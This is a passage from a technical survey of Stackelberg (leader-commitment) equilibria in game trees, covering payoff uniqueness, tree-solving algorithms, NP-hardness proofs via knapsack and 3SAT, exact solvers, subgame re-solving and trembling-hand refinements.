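The result for random tables doesn't automatically apply to trees, because the table of a tree usually repeats some payoffs. If we write the stop-or-continue tree as a table, "stop" gives (5, 1) in both rows. Random payoffs at the leaves would change these numbers, but the two entries would still be equal.

Such repetitions can produce flat regions even when all the leaf payoffs are different. Suppose the leader moves first and can end the game at (3, 1) or let the follower choose between (2, 2) and (0, 0). The follower's plan to choose (0, 0) is a best reply only if the leader ends the game for certain, so its region is a single point, and small changes to the leaf payoffs don't enlarge it. Leonardos and Melolidakis's condition therefore fails, but the leader's payoff is still unique, because she ends the game at (3, 1) and the follower never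 moves.

The following argument, adapted from the proof for persuasion games, suggests that ties built into a tree are always harmless in this way. It is not a published theorem. Suppose the leader has perfect recall and the follower's leaf payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution.

1. Group the leader's commitments by which sequences of her moves have positive weight in the realization plan. Against every commitment in a group, a given follower plan can reach the same set of leaves. Two plans that can reach the same leaves reach each of them with the same probability, because the probability then depends only on chance and the leader's weights. A tie between such plans affects neither player.
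2. Suppose plan j is a best reply to x, and plan k can reach a different set of leaves. Then k sometimes ends at a leaf that j cannot reach, because the probabilities of the leaves reached by each plan add up to 1. Raise the follower's payoff by d at every leaf that j can reach. Plan j gains d and k gains less, so j is now strictly better than k against x.
3. Vary d and hold everything else fixed. By step 2, at most one value of d can let j tie for best against some commitment in the group without letting it strictly beat all plans that reach other leaves, against any commitment in the group. Random payoffs hit this value with probability zero. There are finitely many groups and plans, so with probability one no such coincidence occurs anywhere in the tree.
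4. Now take a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (x, j). If there are no coincidences, the group that contains x also contains some x′ against which j strictly beats every plan that reaches other leaves. Move slightly from x towards x′ by averaging the two realization plans. Plan j still strictly beats those plans, and its remaining ties are harmless. The leader therefore gets almost V(strong) however the follower breaks ties.

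In the stop-or-continue tree, he gets 1 after both "stop" and "punish". These are separate leaves, so payoffs drawn at random would differ between them.

Many models violate the assumption of random leaf payoffs because they give the same payoff to several leaves. In the two-day inspection game, for example, the inspectee gets −9 whether the inspector catches him on Monday or Tuesday. The inspector's payoff is still unique, because complying is the inspectee's only best reply when the probability of inspection on each day exceeds 1/10. Persuasion games also repeat payoffs, since a message affects neither player directly, and Lipnowski and colleagues' theorem allows for this. For other trees with repeated payoffs, one can check whether the follower's reply in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is inducible.

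### Different strategies, different payoffs for the follower

A unique payoff for the leader doesn't imply a unique strategy. In the threat tree of the previous section, she could punish with any probability from 1/6 to 1 and get 0.9, because all these threats lead to the same leaf. Small changes to the leaf payoffs would move the lower limit slightly, but no change can make one sufficient threat better for her than another. In a randomly drawn table, by contrast, the optimal commitment is almost surely unique.

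The follower's payoff can also differ between strong Stackelberg equilibria, because the definition breaks his ties in the leader's favour but has no rule for breaking hers. Suppose he can stop at (1, 1) or continue, after which the leader chooses between (3, 2) and (3, 4). Whatever she commits to, he continues and she gets 3. His payoff can be anything from 2 to 4, depending on the probabilities she chooses.

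In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), how the leader breaks ties matters to the follower, who can misreport his payoffs to steer her towards an equilibrium he likes. In one example, he can get 1 by pretending that a certain reply is always his best one, but only if she picks the equilibrium he wants from several that are equally good for her. If he limits himself to reports that leave her with a single equilibrium, he gets at most 0.

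For almost all leader payoffs, this kind of multiplicity disappears. For each follower plan, the commitments against which it is a best reply produce a polytope of leaf probabilities, and the leader's expected payoff is linear in those probabilities. If two different sets of leaf probabilities were both optimal, two different corners of these polytopes would have to give the leader the same payoff. Because the polytopes have finitely many corners, randomly drawn leader payoffs produce such an equality with probability zero. All strong Stackelberg equilibria then reach each leaf with the same probability and give the follower the same payoff, although the leader's threats at unreached decision points may still differ.

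Persuasion games have a similar property. Lipnowski and colleagues combine their uniqueness theorem with a 2021 result by Li and Norman, and conclude that in almost all finite persuasion games every equilibrium leads to the same probabilities of the follower's actions in each state.

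## Solving a game tree step by step, and where it becomes hard

The linear programs used for the U/D game can solve any finite tree, given a list of both players' plans. But this method requires one program per follower plan, and a follower with thirty separate two-way decisions has more than a billion plans. Some trees can be solved much faster by handling one decision point at a time. This approach resembles backward induction but has to keep track of more, because the leader's best move late in the tree depends on how it affects the follower's earlier choices.

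### Three passes through a tree

Bošanský and colleagues illustrate commitment with a tree in which the follower moves at s1 and s2 and the leader moves at s3 and s4.

```
s1: Follower --- stop ---------------------------------- (0, 2)
    |
    +--- go on --- s2: Follower --- s3: Leader --- a --- (4, 0)
                       |                |
                       |                +--------- b --- (0, 2)
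                       |
                       +----------- s4: Leader --- c --- (0, 1)

|

+--------- d --- (1, 3)
```

The leader's 0 after "stop" is arbitrary, since any number up to 1 would give her the same equilibrium payoffs.

Their algorithm finds the best pure commitment when the players move one at a time, see every earlier move and face no chance moves. It goes through the tree three times:

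1. Work up from the leaves to find the punishment values. At a leader's decision point, take the lowest value among her moves, and at a follower's, the highest among his. This gives 0 at s3 and 1 at s4, so the value at s2 is 1.
2. Work down from the root to find the least the follower must get if he is to go to each place. Below a leader's decision point, this requirement stays the same. Below a follower's, it is the larger of the requirement so far and the highest punishment value among his other moves. He can get 2 by stopping, so s2 must bring him at least 2, and so must s3 and s4. "Stop" must bring him at least 1, the punishment value of s2.
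3. Among the leaves that meet their requirement, pick the one that the leader likes most.

| Leaf | Payoffs | Follower must get at least | Can the leader bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0, 2 | 1 | yes |
| a | 4, 0 | 2 | no |
| b | 0, 2 | 2 | yes |
| c | 0, 1 | 2 | no |
| d | 1, 3 | 2 | yes |

The best of the three possible leaves for the leader is d, which gives her 1. She commits to d at s4 and to the harshest punishment everywhere off the path, which is a at s3. The follower then goes on to s4 and gets 3.

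In this tree she would make the same choices without committing, because a gives her 4 and d gives her 1. Pure commitment therefore gains her nothing. It does help her in the threat tree, where the punishment value after "left" is 0.4. "Right" gives the follower 0.9, more than the required 0.4, so the algorithm picks "right" and the leader gets 0.9 instead of the 0.1 she would get by yielding.

For a game with n decision points and m leaves, the running time grows at most in proportion to n(n + m). Letchford and Conitzer's earlier method, from 2010, records at each decision point every leaf that the leader can bring about from there. In a tree, it takes time proportional to nm. Letchford extends it to games where committing at a decision point lowers the leader's payoff, by also recording the set of commitments that leads to each leaf with the smallest total reduction. This raises the time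 to nm². If committing to punish in the threat tree lowered her payoff by 0.5, for example, the leader would still do it, because 0.9 − 0.5 is more than 0.1. In the four-node tree, she would incur no such reduction.

### Lotteries as line segments

A leader who can randomise can choose among infinitely many outcomes, so a list of leaves is no longer enough. Letchford plots each leaf as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. A lottery between two leaves lies on the line segment between their points, and the algorithm passes these segments up the tree.

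In the four-node tree, the leader can produce any point between (4, 0) and (0, 2) at s3, and any point between (0, 1) and (1, 3) at s4. The follower will go to s3 only if he gets at least 1 there, since 1 is the punishment value of s4. This leaves only the part of the first segment from (2, 1) to (0, 2). The punishment value of s3 is 0, so the whole second segment remains.

If the game started at s2, the leader would choose the point (2, 1) by playing a and b with equal probability at s3 and threatening to play c at s4. This would give her 2, whereas her best pure commitment from s2 would give her 1. But the game starts at s1, where the follower can get 2 by stopping, so continuing must give him at least 2. Only the point (0, 2) on the first segment and the part of the second from (½, 2) to (1, 3) meet this requirement. The leader's best point is again (1, 3), so lotteries don't help her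 in the full tree.

At a leader's decision point, the algorithm also adds segments between points that lie below different moves. It never needs to mix more than two moves, because each point has only two coordinates, the leader's payoff and the follower's. For any mixture of three points, some mixture of two gives the follower the same payoff and the leader at least as much. Cutting a segment creates a new endpoint but removes an old one, so each level of the tree has at most m endpoints and about m²/2 segments. The algorithm takes time proportional to nm².

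### What private signals add

The leader can get more than 1 in the four-node tree if she can also send the follower a private signal when he reaches s2. She tosses a fair coin and recommends a move according to the result. She also commits to behaviour that depends on the recommendation:

| Signal at s2 | Leader at s3 | Leader at s4 | Payoffs if he obeys | His payoff if he disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
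| "Go to s3" | a or b, equally likely | c | 2, 1 | 1 |
| "Go to s4" | a | d | 1, 3 | 0 |

The follower is willing to obey either signal. At s1 he doesn't yet know which one he will get, so he expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 from going on, the same as from stopping. If he goes on, the leader expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. She can get almost as much without relying on favourable ties if she sends the second signal slightly more often and plays a at s3 slightly less often after the first. The follower then strictly prefers to go on and to obey.

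If she sent the signal before he moved at s1, he would stop whenever she recommended s3, because he would then expect only 1 from going on. Her expected payoff would fall to 0.5. She gains from signaling later because he has to decide whether to stop before he sees the signal, so he bases his decision on the average of a bad prospect and a good one.

Bošanský and colleagues call the best commitment of this kind a Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium. It is a probability distribution over pairs of pure strategies, one for each player. The leader draws a pair, plays her own strategy and recommends the other to the follower, who learns each recommendation only when he reaches the decision point concerned. The distribution gives the leader the highest expected payoff among those under which the follower cannot gain by disobeying at any point where he has to move, whether or not he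 also disobeys later. His expected gain is judged given what he can infer about the leader's behaviour from the recommendations so far. As in the merged linear program for tables, no such condition applies to the leader.

Bošanský and colleagues show that, to describe such a distribution, it is enough to specify the probabilities of the signals, the leader's lotteries for as long as the follower obeys, and the harshest punishment after he disobeys. This is much shorter than listing a probability for every pair of complete plans, which the distribution could in principle require.

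Signals also make the achievable payoffs easier to describe. Without signals, the leader must make the follower go either to s3 or to s4, so the achievable points at s2 form two separate segments. With signals, she can mix the two, which adds all the points between the segments. The resulting set is convex (it contains the whole segment between any two of its points), so the algorithm only needs to store its corners. The algorithm cuts off the part where the follower's payoff is too low and passes the rest up the tree. At s1 the cut meets the segment from (2, 1) to (1, 3) at its midpoint, (1.5, 2).

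The number of corners at each level never exceeds the number of leaves, so the running time is proportional to nm. This remains true with chance moves, where the achievable points are weighted averages of points from the branches, because averaging two convex polygons gives a polygon with at most as many corners as the two have together.

The payoff with signals can be far above the strong Stackelberg payoff. If leaf a gave the leader K instead of 4, the same signals would bring her K/4 + ½, which is 100.5 when K = 400. Without signals she would still get 1, because the follower would refuse to go on to s3 unless she promised him b for certain.

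### Chance moves and the knapsack problem

Without signals, chance moves make the problem NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and no such method is known. Letchford proves the hardness using the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

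Suppose there are three items with weights 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 5, and the limit is 6. In the corresponding game, the follower can first stay out, which gives (0, −6), or enter. If he enters, chance picks one of the items with equal probability. For an item of weight w and value v, play continues as follows:

```
Follower --- accept -------------------------- (3v, −3w)
    |
    +------- refuse --- Leader --- spare ----- (0, 0)
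                           |
                           +------ punish ---- (0, −3w)
```

If the leader commits to punishing a refusal, the follower is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and he breaks the tie in her favour by accepting. Each item has a one-in-three chance of coming up, so the threat adds v to her expected payoff and takes w from his. If she commits to sparing him, he refuses and the item affects neither player's payoff. Punishing with a probability between 0 and 1 lowers his payoff without making him accept.

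Committing to punish for an item therefore amounts to packing it. The follower enters as long as the packed items together weigh at most 6, and the leader gets the items' total value. She does best by packing the items of weight 2 and 4, which gives her 8. With more items, finding her best commitment means solving a larger knapsack problem, and each added item doubles the number of possible sets.

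The segment method fails here because threats below different branches of the chance move all lower the follower's expected payoff from that move, which can fall only so far before the follower avoids it. For each item, the achievable payoffs are a point for accepting and a separate segment for refusing. At the chance move, the leader can combine any choice for one item with any choice for another, so the number of pieces can double with each item.

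Signals remove the difficulty by letting the leader pack a fraction of an item. She can always recommend accepting the two lighter items and recommend accepting the heaviest only a quarter of the time, punishing refusal whenever she recommends accepting. The expected weight is 2 + 3 + ¼ × 4 = 6, and her payoff is 3 + 4 + ¼ × 5 = 8.25. Packing with fractions is easy because one can take the items in order of value per unit of weight until the knapsack is full. The same rule fails here for whole items, because it would pack only the two lighter ones, worth 7, and leave one unit of space unused.

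Only finding the equilibrium is hard. The game is finite, so a strong Stackelberg equilibrium exists, and all such equilibria give the leader 8. However, her value is not the same in every subgame perfect equilibrium of the commitment game, because accepting is never strictly better for the follower than refusing. If he breaks ties against her, he refuses every item and she gets 0. A small bonus for accepting solves this. If he gets 0.01 more whenever he accepts, his only best reply to her commitment is to enter, accept the two packed items and refuse the third, apart from differences in what he plans to do after staying out. The leader then gets 8 in every subgame perfect equilibrium of the commitment game. For any set of whole-number weights, a small enough bonus does not change which packings are feasible, so the problem is just as hard when the value is unique.

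### Simultaneous moves and hidden information

This kind of hardness doesn't require chance, because the leader can randomize instead. Bošanský and colleagues give her one opening move per item. The follower moves simultaneously, either entering or guessing her item. Guessing gives him an expected payoff of exactly minus the weight limit if all her moves are equally likely, and much more if he guesses one that she favours. She therefore has to choose evenly if she wants him to enter. Guessing replaces the option of staying out, and the accept-or-refuse stage also becomes simultaneous but keeps the same payoffs.

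A leader with unused capacity might prefer to favour a valuable item slightly. To rule this out, the proof adds many items of weight and value 1, so that she can always fill that capacity with them instead.

Hidden information leads to the same result through a different problem, 3SAT. It asks whether one can assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and holds if at least one of them is correct. In Letchford's game, the follower starts by choosing a part of the tree, and the leader can't see which part he chose. She names one of N variables and, in some parts, then gives it a truth value. The parts work as follows:

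- In the target part, both players get 1 if he correctly predicts the truth value she gives, and 0 otherwise. The leader gets 0 in all the other parts.
- Each variable has a part that pays him N if she names that variable. She must therefore name each variable with probability 1/N, or he will do better by choosing the part for her favourite. This also forces her to fix the truth values in advance, since any doubt about them would make the target part worth less than 1 to him.
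- Each clause has a part that pays him N/2 if she names one of its variables and gives it the wrong value for that clause. If all three alternatives in the clause are wrong, he expects 3/2 and leaves the target part. If at most two are wrong, he expects at most 1 and stays.

The leader can get a payoff of 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. The difficulty comes from her information sets, which make her use the same truth values in every part of the tree.

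When several paths lead to the same position and the leader must behave the same way there regardless of the path, finding the best pure commitment is still easy, but finding the best randomized commitment becomes NP-hard. Unlike most earlier work on such games, *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) lets strategies depend on the history of play.

The next table summarises the results for two players. Every row except the last is about trees, and "signals" means the leader can use both lotteries and signals.

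| Type of game | Best lottery | Best lottery with signals |
|---|---|---|
| One player moves at a time, no chance, nothing hidden | time proportional to nm² | time proportional to nm |
| The same with chance moves | NP-hard | time proportional to nm |
| Simultaneous moves | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Hidden information, no chance | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Several paths to one position, no chance | NP-hard | left open |

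Bošanský and colleagues at first announced a hardness result for the bottom right entry but withdrew it after finding an error in the proof.

For payoff tables, finding an optimal commitment is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium. In trees, finding a Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-complete, but finding an optimal commitment becomes NP-hard in many cases. A Nash equilibrium only requires each player to reply optimally to the others, while an optimal commitment must also be the best one for the leader, which in the knapsack game means comparing packings.

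### Approximate answers

An approximate answer is much easier to find when chance moves are the only obstacle. Bošanský and colleagues adapt a standard method for the knapsack problem, dividing the leader's payoff range into small steps and building a table for every part of the tree. For each step k, the table gives the most the leader can offer the follower while getting at least k. For s3 in the four-node tree, the entry for a leader payoff of 2 would be 1, because an even lottery gives the leader 2 and the follower 1.

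The algorithm fills in the tables from the leaves up. At a chance move or a leader's decision point, it combines entries from the branches below. At a follower's decision point, it deletes any offer that is worse for him than the punishment value of another move.

The tables round only the leader's payoffs, because rounding the follower's could change his choice and greatly reduce her payoff. The total rounding error is at most one step per level of the tree, so a small enough step gives any desired accuracy. If U is the range of her payoffs, H the height of the tree, T its size and ε the error she will tolerate, the running time is proportional to (UH/ε)³T. Halving the error multiplies the time by about eight. For pure commitments, the exponent is 2 instead of 3.

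Bošanský and colleagues leave open whether a similar method exists for simultaneous moves, and conjecture that it doesn't.

### Exact solvers

NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, so exact methods may still solve many trees of practical size. In 2015 Branislav Bošanský and Jiří Čermák published a mixed-integer program for trees with both chance moves and hidden information. Such a program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. Ling and Brown (2021), in *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, write out a close variant. It has four main ingredients:

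- For the leader, a realization plan.
- For the follower, a realization plan whose weights must all be 0 or 1, so that he plays a pure plan.
- For each leaf, a variable that can't exceed either player's weight for the moves leading there. Because the follower's weight is 0 or 1, the smaller of the two weights equals their product, so the program never has to multiply two variables.
- For each follower sequence, a variable measuring how much he would lose by choosing it. The program forces this loss to be zero for every sequence he uses, which makes his plan a best response.

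The program then maximises the leader's expected payoff over both players' plans, so it breaks the follower's ties in her favour. It needs far fewer variables than a full table of plans, but it has one 0-or-1 variable for each follower sequence, and a solver may still have to try many combinations of their values.

*Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2016) takes a shortcut by first solving a linear program that lets the leader send signals recommending moves to the follower. Her payoff in this program is at least her strong Stackelberg payoff, because she could always send the same recommendation. If the solution never recommends two different moves at the same information set, it is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Otherwise, the method picks an information set with conflicting recommendations and solves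 the program again for each move there, allowing only that move to be recommended.

In the four-node tree, the linear program with signals gives the leader 1.5 and recommends both s3 and s4 at s2. Allowing only s3 gives 0, and allowing only s4 gives 1, so the strong Stackelberg payoff is 1 and the search ends after three linear programs. In larger trees, the method can skip any branch whose upper bound is below the best payoff found so far. When the tree has chance moves, the method uses a modified program that still gives an upper bound.

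Čermák and colleagues compared three variants of this method with the 2015 program on 844 random games in which the follower had between about 300,000 and 3 million plans. The 2015 program solved 151 of them within 30 seconds, and its slowest case took two and a half hours. The most consistent new variant, which adds 0-or-1 variables only where recommendations conflict, solved 839 within 30 seconds and never took more than 57 seconds. A variant that uses only linear programs solved more games in under a second (69% of them), but took almost 13 minutes on one.

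The gain was smaller in a search game where two patrols try to intercept an intruder. With six steps, the 2015 program took almost 12 hours and the new variants took about three. The intruder has few sequences in this game, so the 2015 program needs few 0-or-1 variables. The linear program with signals is also larger, because it needs variables for pairs of sequences, one from each player.

Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld, in *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2018), avoid building the whole tree by replacing large parts of it with single decision points, where the leader can pick directly among the most favourable leaves below. This overstates what the leader can achieve, because it ignores the follower's choices in those parts. If the solution uses one of these points, the algorithm replaces it with more of the real tree and solves again.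 Otherwise, the solution is exact.

The exact version has to expand every part of the tree that shares a follower information set with a part already expanded, which limits the savings. Černý and colleagues therefore also tested a faster version without this rule, on games of about 11 million nodes in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer network. With cautious settings, the median loss relative to the exact answer was zero, and the linear programs were often less than an eighth of their full size. With the most aggressive settings, the programs shrank to about 3% of full size in some games, while the median loss in the worst group of games was 6.4%. Smaller programs didn't always save much time, because the algorithm sometimes had to solve many of them.

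### Solving the rest of the game during play

For games that are too large to solve in advance, Ling and Brown have the leader start with a rough plan for the whole game, called a blueprint, and compute a better plan for the rest when play reaches a subgame. This can go wrong because the follower knows she will revise her plan and may change his earlier moves.

In the paper's example, chance first picks branch A or B with equal probability. The follower then exits or stays, and staying leads to a subgame.

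| Branch | Follower exits | He stays, blueprint | He stays, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Under the blueprint, the follower stays in A and exits in B, which gives the leader an average of 1.5. Each new plan gives her 1 more within its subgame, but he now exits in A and stays in B, so her average falls to 0.5. To prevent this, Ling and Brown limit the follower's payoff under a new plan. Here he must get at least 0 in A and at most 2 in B. With such limits, his earlier moves remain best responses, and the leader never does worse than under the blueprint.

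One test of the method used Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. With five cards each, the game has about 2.7 million sequences. Solving the whole game at once used more than 50 gigabytes of memory and took about five hours to improve on the blueprint's payoff of 5.03, although it then reached 5.65. Computing new plans during play reached 5.29 with at most 100 seconds per subgame. In a simplified poker game with eight card ranks, the software hadn't finished setting up the optimization program for the whole game after three hours, but computing new plans during play still improved slightly on the blueprint.

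*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) returns to solving games stage by stage. It converts the original game, without losing any information, into one whose states also describe the players' beliefs and the follower's credible best responses. Ordinary value iteration lacks this extra information. One of the paper's tests is the centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let it continue. At length six, two of the methods compared found a payoff of 4.67 for the leader, one in 3.68 seconds and the other in 0.11. The linear and mixed-integer programs took about 20 and 7 seconds at length two, and the paper lists no results for them from length three on.

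## When the follower may slip: choosing among equally good commitments

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium leaves much of the leader's behaviour unspecified at points that play should never reach. Her actions there have to deter the follower, but they need not be good for her. Two commitments deter him equally well in the tree below, which is adapted from *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* (Farina, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018).

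```
Leader --- settle ------------------------------- (5, 5)
    |
    +----- enter --- Follower --- comply -------- (10, 1)
                         |
                         +------- defy --- Leader --- burn ----- (0, 0)

|

+------ salvage -- (1, 0)
```

If the leader enters, the follower gets 1 by complying and 0 by defying, whatever the leader does afterwards. So he complies, and she gets 10. She can commit to burning, salvaging or any lottery between them if he defies, and each of these plans belongs to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. But if he defies by mistake, burning gives her 0 and salvaging gives her 1. If he slips one time in a hundred, committing to burn is worth 9.90 to her and committing to salvage is worth 9.91.

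### Trembles

Game theorists model such mistakes as trembles, an idea Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. Every action must be played with at least some small probability, so play sometimes reaches every decision point. They solve this perturbed game, let the minimum probabilities shrink to zero and study the limit of the solutions. In the tree above, salvaging is better than burning for every positive slip probability, so in the limit the leader salvages for certain and still gets 10.

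Trembles also narrow the choice in the earlier threat tree, where any probability of punishment from 1/6 to 1 gave the leader 0.9. If the follower sometimes goes left by mistake, each punishment lowers her payoff by 0.1, so she should punish with probability 1/6, the lowest in that range, which leaves him indifferent. If he slips one time in a hundred, this gives her only about 0.0008 more than certain punishment would. But if he breaks the tie by going left, she gets about 0.08 instead of 0.9. A leader unsure how he would break the tie would sensibly give up part of the 0.0008 gain and punish a little more often.

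The results depend on how one models the mistakes. In another example from Farina and colleagues, the follower can stop, which gives each player 3, or continue. If he continues, the leader plays safe or bold, and he then plays A or B without seeing her choice. Safe gives each player 0. Bold gives each player −2 if he plays A and 1 if he plays B.

Suppose the follower makes mistakes in choosing a complete plan, and "continue, then A" is as likely as "continue, then B". Bold then gives the leader an average of −½ whenever he continues, so she plays safe. If he instead makes separate mistakes at each decision point, he will still almost always play B after continuing by accident. Bold is then worth almost 1, so she should play it. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) makes the corresponding point about correlated equilibrium, that adding trembles to the table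 of complete plans generally doesn't rule out bad play off the path.

There are two standard ways to put trembles at the decision points. In an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, players allow for everyone's future mistakes, including their own, while in a quasi-perfect equilibrium they allow only for their opponents'.

Preparing for uncertainty about the follower's payoffs is different from preparing for his slips. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) has the leader plan for the worst case among the payoffs he might have. Suppose he might get 2 instead of 0 after "salvage". Farina and colleagues write that a robust leader would then settle for 5. That is correct if she has the same doubt about his payoff after "burn". If she doubts only his payoff after "salvage", she can still get 10 by committing to burn, which is the worse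 commitment when he slips. Neither answer matches the commitment she would choose if she allowed for his slips.

### Quasi-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium

Marchesi and colleagues extend quasi-perfection to games with commitment. In a quasi-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower plays a best response at each of his information sets and the leader's commitment is optimal at each of hers, including those reached only by mistake. Each player allows for the other's future mistakes but not their own.

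For the formal definition, attach to every strategy a sequence of strategies that converges to it and gives every action a positive probability. Write xₖ for the k-th member of the sequence for the leader's strategy x, and yₖ for the k-th member of the sequence for the follower's strategy y. Let xₖ[I: x′] be the plan that follows x′ at the leader's information set I and at all her later ones, and follows xₖ everywhere else. The pair (x, y) is a quasi-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium if one can choose the sequences so that, for every k:

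1. At each of the follower's information sets, what y prescribes there is part of a best continuation against xₖ.
2. For every I, and also for the game as a whole, and for every alternative x′, there is a follower strategy y′ that meets condition 1 against xₖ[I: x′ₖ] and satisfies

**L(xₖ[I: x], yₖ) ≥ L(xₖ[I: x′], y′ₖ)**

The subscripts show whose trembles count. From I onwards, the leader compares x with x′ without her own trembles, but the follower's strategies yₖ and y′ₖ include his. He responds to xₖ or x′ₖ, which include her trembles. Condition 2 requires the inequality to hold for at least one y′, which leaves the tie-breaking rule open. Requiring it for every such y′ gives the strong version.

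In the first tree, let I be the leader's decision after "defy", and compare burning (x) with salvaging (x′). The follower's best response to either plan is to comply, but under yₖ he defies with a small positive probability. Salvaging therefore gives the leader slightly more for every k, so condition 2 excludes burning.

This definition does not show how to find an equilibrium, so Marchesi and colleagues look for perturbed games whose equilibria lead to one. They set a minimum weight for each sequence of a player's moves. These minimums are polynomials in a number ε and vanish as ε goes to zero. The minimum for a longer sequence must vanish faster than the minimum for the sequence it extends.

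The last requirement prevents trembles from distorting choices off the path. Suppose the leader can take 5 at once or go on and choose between 0 and 1. If the minimum weight is ε for going on and ε/3 for each later choice, she goes on with probability ε and gives the choice of 0 a weight of ε/3. Once she has gone on, she therefore chooses 0 a third of the time, however small ε is. If the minimum for the later choices is ε² instead, this share is ε²/ε = ε, which goes to zero as ε does.

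Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen earlier used the minimum εⁿ for a sequence of n moves to find ordinary quasi-perfect equilibria. The new family includes theirs and yields some equilibria that theirs does not. Marchesi and colleagues leave open whether it yields all of them.

### When the limit is not a strong equilibrium

A refinement should select among the equilibria of the original game. Farina and colleagues show that trembles do this for plain Stackelberg equilibria, which leave the tie-breaking rule open, but not for strong ones. They use this tree:

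```
Follower --- stop -------------------------- (1, 1)
    |
    +------- trust --- Leader --- honour --- (10, 1)
                          |
                          +------ betray --- (0, 0)
```

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to honouring the follower's trust, he breaks the tie in her favour by trusting her, and she gets 10. In a perturbed game, she must betray him with some small probability ε. Trusting her is then worth at most 1 − ε to him, so he stops, apart from his own trembles. In the limit as ε goes to 0, she commits to honouring, he stops and she gets 1. This is a plain Stackelberg equilibrium, because stopping is one of his best responses and he could answer any other commitment by stopping too, but it isn't a strong one, because he doesn't break the tie in her favour.

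The proof for plain equilibria shows where the strong version goes wrong:

1. Let (xₖ, yₖ) be equilibria of perturbed games that converge to (x, y) as the trembles vanish. Payoffs are continuous, and every strategy is close to one that the perturbed games allow, so y is a best response to x.
2. Take any alternative commitment x′ and approximate it by commitments x′ₖ that the perturbed games allow. Since (xₖ, yₖ) is a plain equilibrium, x′ₖ has a best response y′ₖ that gives the leader no more than she gets from (xₖ, yₖ).
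3. Some subsequence of the y′ₖ converges to a strategy y′. As in step 1, y′ is a best response to x′, and it gives her no more than (x, y). A plain equilibrium requires one such reply to every x′, so (x, y) is a plain equilibrium.

For a strong equilibrium, step 3 would have to cover every best response to x′, but it covers only those that are limits of best responses in the perturbed games. Every such limit is a best response to x′, but some best responses are not such limits. In the example, "trust" is a best response when the leader is certain to honour, but never when the leader trembles.

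This can happen only if the leader's value is not unique. Every plain Stackelberg equilibrium gives her a value between V(weak) and V(strong), which are 1 and 10 here. If the two are equal, every plain equilibrium gives her V(strong) and is therefore a strong equilibrium, so the limits are strong equilibria too. For example, if trusting an honourable leader gave the follower 1.01 instead of 1, he would trust her as long as she betrayed him less than about 1% of the time, and she would get 10 in the limit.

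Breaking ties against the leader can also fail under trembles, which then help her. Suppose the follower makes all the moves. He can stop at (1, 1) or continue and choose between (0, 1) and (0, 0). A follower who breaks ties against the leader continues and picks (0, 1), giving her 0. If he must allow for his own future mistakes, continuing is worth slightly less than 1 to him, so he stops and she gets 1. Under quasi-perfect trembles, he ignores those mistakes and remains indifferent. Farina and colleagues leave open whether weak equilibria can fail this way under quasi-perfect trembles.

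If the follower breaks ties against the leader, the perturbed games may have no equilibrium. The threat tree has a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, but once the follower can slip, the leader wants to punish with the smallest probability above 1/6, and no such probability exists.

### Computing refined commitments

Choosing a different tie-breaking rule or adding trembles doesn't make the problem easier in general. Farina and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any Stackelberg equilibrium, refined or not, gives the leader at least a given payoff. They adapt the previous section's 3SAT game, in which the follower may be indifferent between the target part and other parts even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

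Their version changes the follower's payoffs to remove these ties. Suppose there are three variables, and the leader names each one a third of the time and follows a satisfying assignment. The follower then gets 1 in the target part, about 0.98 in a variable's part and at most 0.89 in a clause's part. He therefore strictly prefers the target part, and every Stackelberg equilibrium gives the leader 1. If no assignment satisfies every clause, every equilibrium gives her less than 1.

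Marchesi and colleagues compute a quasi-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium in games without chance moves by adapting Čermák and colleagues' method of branching on conflicting recommendations. They add the minimum weights to its linear programs and apply each recommendation only to the probability left over after the trembles. Because the minimum weights can be extremely small, they use exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. They also had to fix a solver error that appeared when the fractions became too small.

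The method was tested on a search game with two patrols and on Goofspiel with three cards per player. In the search game, an intruder tries to reach a target worth 5 or 10 to him, and can use a turn to erase his tracks. If the patrols catch him, he gets 0 and the leader gets 1. The Goofspiel game has only 36 possible plays, because the prizes come up in a fixed order. The method can handle games with thousands of nodes.

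The experiments measure running time and how far the leader's payoff falls below her strong Stackelberg payoff when the trembles have a fixed positive size. They do not measure how much a refined commitment would raise her payoff against a follower who slips. In the tree at the start of this section, it would raise her payoff by 0.01 per play at a slip rate of 1%. The gain is larger only if the follower slips more often or the punishment lowers the leader's payoff more. Bulinski and colleagues recommend other methods for a follower who regularly accepts slightly worse replies.

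The method also gives only approximate answers, because it solves the game for one small ε rather than in the limit as ε goes to zero. It can be rerun with smaller values, but Marchesi and colleagues leave open whether some positive ε is always small enough to give an exact answer. For zero-sum trees without commitment, *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm.

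### A follower who looks only a few moves ahead

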